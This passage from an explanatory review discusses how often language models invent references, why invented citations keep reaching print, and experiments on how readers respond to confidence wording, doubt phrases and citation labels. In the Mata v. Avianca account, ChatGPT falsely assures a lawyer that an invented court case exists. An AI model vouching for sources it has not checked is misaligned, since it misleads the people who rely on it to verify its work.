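While these counts were rising, newer models seemed to be inventing fewer references. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One finding came from Walters and Wilder, who asked ChatGPT in 2023 for short literature reviews and searched for every work it cited. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports their results as 55% of references invented for GPT-3.5 and 18% for GPT-4. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented a reference. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the rate for the frontier models in their data as at or near zero.

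Queen and Zou class this finding and 21 others as "expired", meaning that the trend across models puts the effect at a fifth or less of its original size by September 2026. The original figure here was 55%, so it could still be as high as 11%. They note that some models still invent references. Their analysis was published on the web without peer review, but others can easily check the result for the newest models.

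Both trends can be real. The number of invented references that reach print depends on how many references authors request from models, $R$, the share that the models invent, $h$, and the share of inventions that someone catches, $c$:

$$N = R \times h \times (1 - c)$$

Suppose authors ask language models for 1,000 references, the models invent half of them, and authors or editors catch 80% of the invented ones. Then 100 invented references reach print. If requests grow to 10,000 and the invented share falls to 10%, the same catch rate lets 200 into print, even though the models invent a much smaller share.

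Publication delay explains part of the mismatch. Biomedical papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so an article published on 31 March 2026 was probably submitted between mid-September and late December 2025. The *PNAS* and *Lancet* audits end in early 2026 and can't reflect models released that summer. But delay can't be the whole explanation, because invented references were also rising on arXiv, where preprints appear much sooner after submission.

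The models that authors were using at the time also matter. In response to the retest, Topaz said that invented references have probably increased because of wider use of language models, including ones that aren't the newest, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*. HalluHard suggests that even authors using the best models available when they wrote most of the audited papers would have been at risk. Without search, 38.6% of claims on research questions by Claude Opus 4.5, which came out only in November 2025, had a wrong reference, though some of those references may have been real papers with wrong details.

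The audits can't show how much of the rise comes from people using models without search, because none of them recorded which tool an author used. Answers from memory are a likely cause, since HalluHard shows that search greatly reduces wrong references. But the steepest rise in Zhao and colleagues' data starts in mid-2024, well after researchers had begun using models to write. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research assistants may have caused it by making citations easy to collect. If so, search lowered $h$ in the formula but raised $R$ by more.

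Models invent references mainly when the prompt asks for citations. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten commercial models. The models gave no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't ask for sources. When at least three models gave the same citation, it was real 95.6% of the time, compared with a baseline of 16.5%. One would expect this if models agree more often on references they recall than on ones they make up.

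The topic of the request probably matters too. Walters and Wilder's prompts were for general literature reviews, while half of HalluHard's research questions came from papers with between 5 and 30 citations. Queen and Zou's own results support this, since they class hallucination in niche domains as weakened rather than expired. A specialist's request is more like HalluHard's questions. In one urology paper from the *Lancet* audit, 18 of the 30 references checked were invented, and all of them fitted its narrow surgical subject.

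Delay and the use of older models are enough to reconcile the two findings, though the other explanations may also contribute. If the retest's result holds in ordinary use and authors move to the newer models, the share of papers with invented references should start to fall during 2027. If the share keeps rising, the retest's prompts were probably too easy, or many authors are still using older models.

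### What court cases can establish

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline in New York over an injury. In 2023 his lawyers filed a brief that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and it replied that the case existed and could be found in the major legal databases. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

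The record of this case shows that the citations were false and, because it includes the exchanges with ChatGPT, that the lawyer tried to check the source by asking the model that had invented it. ChatGPT generated its assurance that the source was real without searching for it. An audit that counted wrong citations would have missed this failed check. The case involved a 2023 product without access to a legal database, so it is weak evidence of what a current assistant would do.

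Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It had hundreds of entries by the end of 2025. Retraction Watch tracks withdrawn scientific papers. Korea JoongAng Daily, citing its data, reports that journals have retracted 205 papers from Korean institutions since 2023 for issues with AI-generated material and 316 for problems with citations or sources.

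These counts don't give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings or papers people prepared with AI. Five hundred bad filings would be 1% of 50,000 but 0.01% of 5 million. The counts also miss errors that no one noticed. They can rise because more lawyers use AI, models get worse, or judges and opposing lawyers have learned to check.

Invented legal cases are also much easier to notice than misdescribed ones. Anyone with a legal database can discover that a case doesn't exist, but showing that a real case doesn't support an argument requires reading it. Case reports therefore probably overrepresent invented cases relative to misdescribed ones. In HalluHard, misdescribed sources were the more common failure.

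Automatic checking has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* tested five models on legal citations, some with planted or model-generated errors. When GPT-5 could search legal databases and the web repeatedly, it caught every non-existent case and 97.1% of wrong case names, but 84.0% of citations that misrepresented what a case said and 82.6% of misquotations. A court that used such a checker on every filing would also know how many filings it had checked, a number that today's trackers lack.

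## Experiments on how readers interpret confidence and citations

A label that correctly gives a claim's origin helps only if readers notice it and understand what it means. Suppose a system marks "The bridge opened in 1932" as a quotation from a leaflet. A reader who takes "quoted" to mean "true" will accept the date even if it is a misprint.

Many experiments measure only whether a signal makes people trust an answer more, but more trust isn't always better. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more did better when its answer was right but worse when it was wrong. A useful signal has to raise trust in right answers and lower it in wrong ones, or lead people to better decisions.

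### What readers infer from the wording

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' confidence with readers' estimates of how likely the models were to be right. They showed each of 301 people in the United States a model's answers to 40 questions. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right, using only its text. The researchers measured the models' confidence from their token probabilities.

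In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. They could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' probabilities separated the two fairly well. Each cell below gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance), then the calibration error.

| Model | Model's probabilities | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, wording matched to the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
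| GPT-3.5 | 0.75, 0.10 | 0.59, 0.26 | 0.69, 0.15 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75, 0.15 | 0.60, 0.29 | 0.65, 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78, 0.14 | 0.59, 0.17 | 0.69, 0.11 |

On the exam questions, readers mostly erred by overestimating the models' accuracy. The questions were harder than usual for the models because Steyvers and colleagues had chosen them to cover a wide range of confidence. The models got only 50–63% right, and readers would probably have overestimated the models less on easier questions.

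The last column comes from a second experiment with another 179 people. Steyvers and colleagues had the models word their answers as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of the probability the model assigned to the answer, and readers' estimates rose and fell with the wording. The researchers then kept only the ratings for answers whose wording matched the model's probability. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched probabilities up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" matched those above 0.65 and up to 0.75, and "sure" matched anything higher.

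The gain from matched wording is therefore simulated, since nobody used a system whose wording always fitted its confidence. The researchers also picked the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the method look better. But even averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the results for GPT-3.5 (an AUROC of 0.65 and a calibration error of 0.20) were better than with ordinary explanations.

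The second experiment also varied the length of the explanations. Readers were more confident in answers with long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than in those with short ones (24 to 34 words), and least confident when the model gave only its answer and how sure it was. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. A long explanation of how a model reached an answer may therefore make the answer more convincing even if the model invented the explanation.

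Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates, but not their accuracy on the exam questions. Participants also answered these questions themselves, and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They had a better idea of when to doubt the model, but lacked the knowledge to choose a better answer.

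### Doubt in the first person

A warning is more useful to people who can look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resource, including the web. Three of the four groups also saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of them wrong. For two of those groups, a random half of the answers expressed doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

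| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half with general doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Expressing doubt in the first person raised people's accuracy by about nine percentage points, so it affected more than trust. Expressing doubt in general terms had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly, so we can't conclude that the first person works better. First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system again.

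The design favoured doubt. The AI was wrong half the time, so almost any reason to rely on it less would help, and people with no AI did best of all. Within the first-person group, a doubtful phrase raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. If an AI is wrong on a share $w$ of questions, doubt placed at random therefore helps only if

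$$8.4\,w > 3.0\,(1-w)$$

which means that $w$ must be above about 26%. The same calculation for general doubt gives about 43%. These thresholds are rough, because they rest on an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error. But they suggest that an assistant with a low error rate has to aim its doubt at its mistakes, or the doubt will do more harm than good.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants why the system had expressed doubt in its answers. Of the 186 who saw such answers, 102 thought the system couldn't settle the question, for example because it had found conflicting sources. A few thought it was avoiding liability or wasn't allowed to give medical advice. The expressions of doubt gave no reason, and the researchers had placed them at random, so none of these explanations was right.

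Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this in a simulated trivia task by varying the phrase that opened each answer.

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

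"Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" differed by 32 points, which few people would expect. Every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the exact gaps are unreliable. The broad pattern agrees with Steyvers and colleagues' results. Readers notice strong doubt, but developers can't assume that readers will take a milder phrase to mean the intended probability.

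### Valid and random citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether citations raise trust even when they are unrelated to the answer. On a website, 303 people each asked ten questions of their own and received ChatGPT answers of up to three sentences. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations. Some people got citations that were the top results of a web search for the answer's text, while others got citations taken at random from other people's questions.

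The website added its citations after the model had answered, even the ones that Ding and colleagues call valid, and nobody checked whether those citations supported the answer.

On a scale from 1 to 10, trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. Having any citations raised trust only slightly, by roughly a sixth of the standard deviation of the ratings.

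According to the paper's abstract, the gain held even for random citations, but the evidence for this is thin. In a regression, including citations added 0.39 points and making them random subtracted 0.27, which leaves random citations only about 0.13 points ahead of no citations. Ding and colleagues report no test of whether this difference is distinguishable from zero.

The 0.27-point penalty is hard to explain. Citations appeared as bare numbers, and readers could see a web address only by moving the mouse over one, which they did for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%. For those answers alone to produce the penalty, trust in each would have to fall by about 2.7 points, but answers whose random citations people had checked still averaged 7.55. The analysis treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so some of the penalty may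 reflect chance differences between the people in the two groups. This also makes the overall gain from citations less certain.

People trusted answers less when they had checked the citations. Checking may not have caused the lower trust, because people chose which answers to check and may have picked ones they already doubted. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answers about as much as answers with no citations. Finding an irrelevant link had no detectable effect on their trust in later answers. The experiment didn't measure whether the answers were right or whether anyone caught a mistake.

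Readers may also overstate how much they check. Kim and colleagues' participants reported relying on their own reading of the linked sources for 64–72% of answers, but they clicked a link for only 31–35%. Some had apparently read only the list of links. One wrote that if a link's title agreed with the AI, "then I assumed it was the right answer", a check that a post-rationalised citation would easily pass.

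### Recent trials of labels and citations

The largest recent trial, reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), tested confidence and source labels on chatbot answers. Each of 5,151 American AI users saw one conversation about gardening, maths or medicine, with a right or a wrong answer. Some saw no label, while others saw a confidence rating in words or as a percentage, icons for sources, or icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach". The labels had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy people found the chatbot, and the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the label.

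Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight users suggest one reason why confidence labels have so little effect. Some interviewees read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its work. Readers can therefore mistake a label about how likely an answer is to be right for one about where the answer came from or whether it was checked. Interviewees preferred excerpts from sources to plain links, because an excerpt showed them which part of the answer came from the source.

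*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested something closer to the "computed" label in the bridge example. Its chatbot analyses data and cites the analysis steps behind each claim. Participants rated the claims' accuracy at 2.55 on average with citations, 2.44 with the program code and 0.93 with neither. They also understood the system better with citations than with code. But the accuracy ratings measure how accurate the claims seemed, so they can't show whether the citations helped anyone find an error.

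Neither trial used different labels for quoted, inferred and unverified text within one answer. No 2026 preprint seems to report such a trial, though one may have appeared elsewhere. The idea that separate labels would help readers is therefore a plausible guess based on experiments with other signals.

### The cost of labels

Labels that warn of doubt will also fall on many right answers, because models' confidence separates right from wrong only imperfectly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a model that is wrong 25% of the time. To get only 5% of its remaining answers wrong by withholding the most doubtful ones, it would have to discard over half of its right answers. If it labelled the withheld answers instead, at least 600 of every 1,000 answers would carry a warning, including about 375 right ones, and people might well stop reading the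 warnings.

The experiments with readers are too short to show whether this happens, since someone who uses an assistant every day will see thousands of labels. Participants answered eight questions in Kim and colleagues' experiment. In Ding and colleagues' experiment they asked ten, and the rate at which they checked citations didn't change noticeably.

Some readers miss a label even in a short experiment. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) labelled comments as the work of a person, an AI or both, and only 82% of participants correctly identified the label they had seen. The labels still shifted trust in the comments, even though the participants were highly familiar with AI.

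If a system labels only doubtful claims, readers may take a missing warning as a sign that someone has checked the claim. One of Kim and colleagues' participants reported assuming that the AI was mostly right whenever it seemed confident, but the participants as a whole showed little sign of this. People who saw general doubt on half the answers agreed with 84.7% of the unmarked ones, compared with 79.5% for people who saw first-person doubt and 80.9% for people who saw no doubt. When an unmarked answer was wrong, both groups that saw doubt did at least about as well as the group that didn't. This is only a rough comparison, because the experiment wasn't designed to test how people treat unmarked answers.

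A developer can avoid the ambiguity by labelling every sentence, as in the bridge pipeline, where anything without a matching log entry is "unverified". But if most of an answer comes from the model's memory, that label will appear on most of its sentences, including many that are true.
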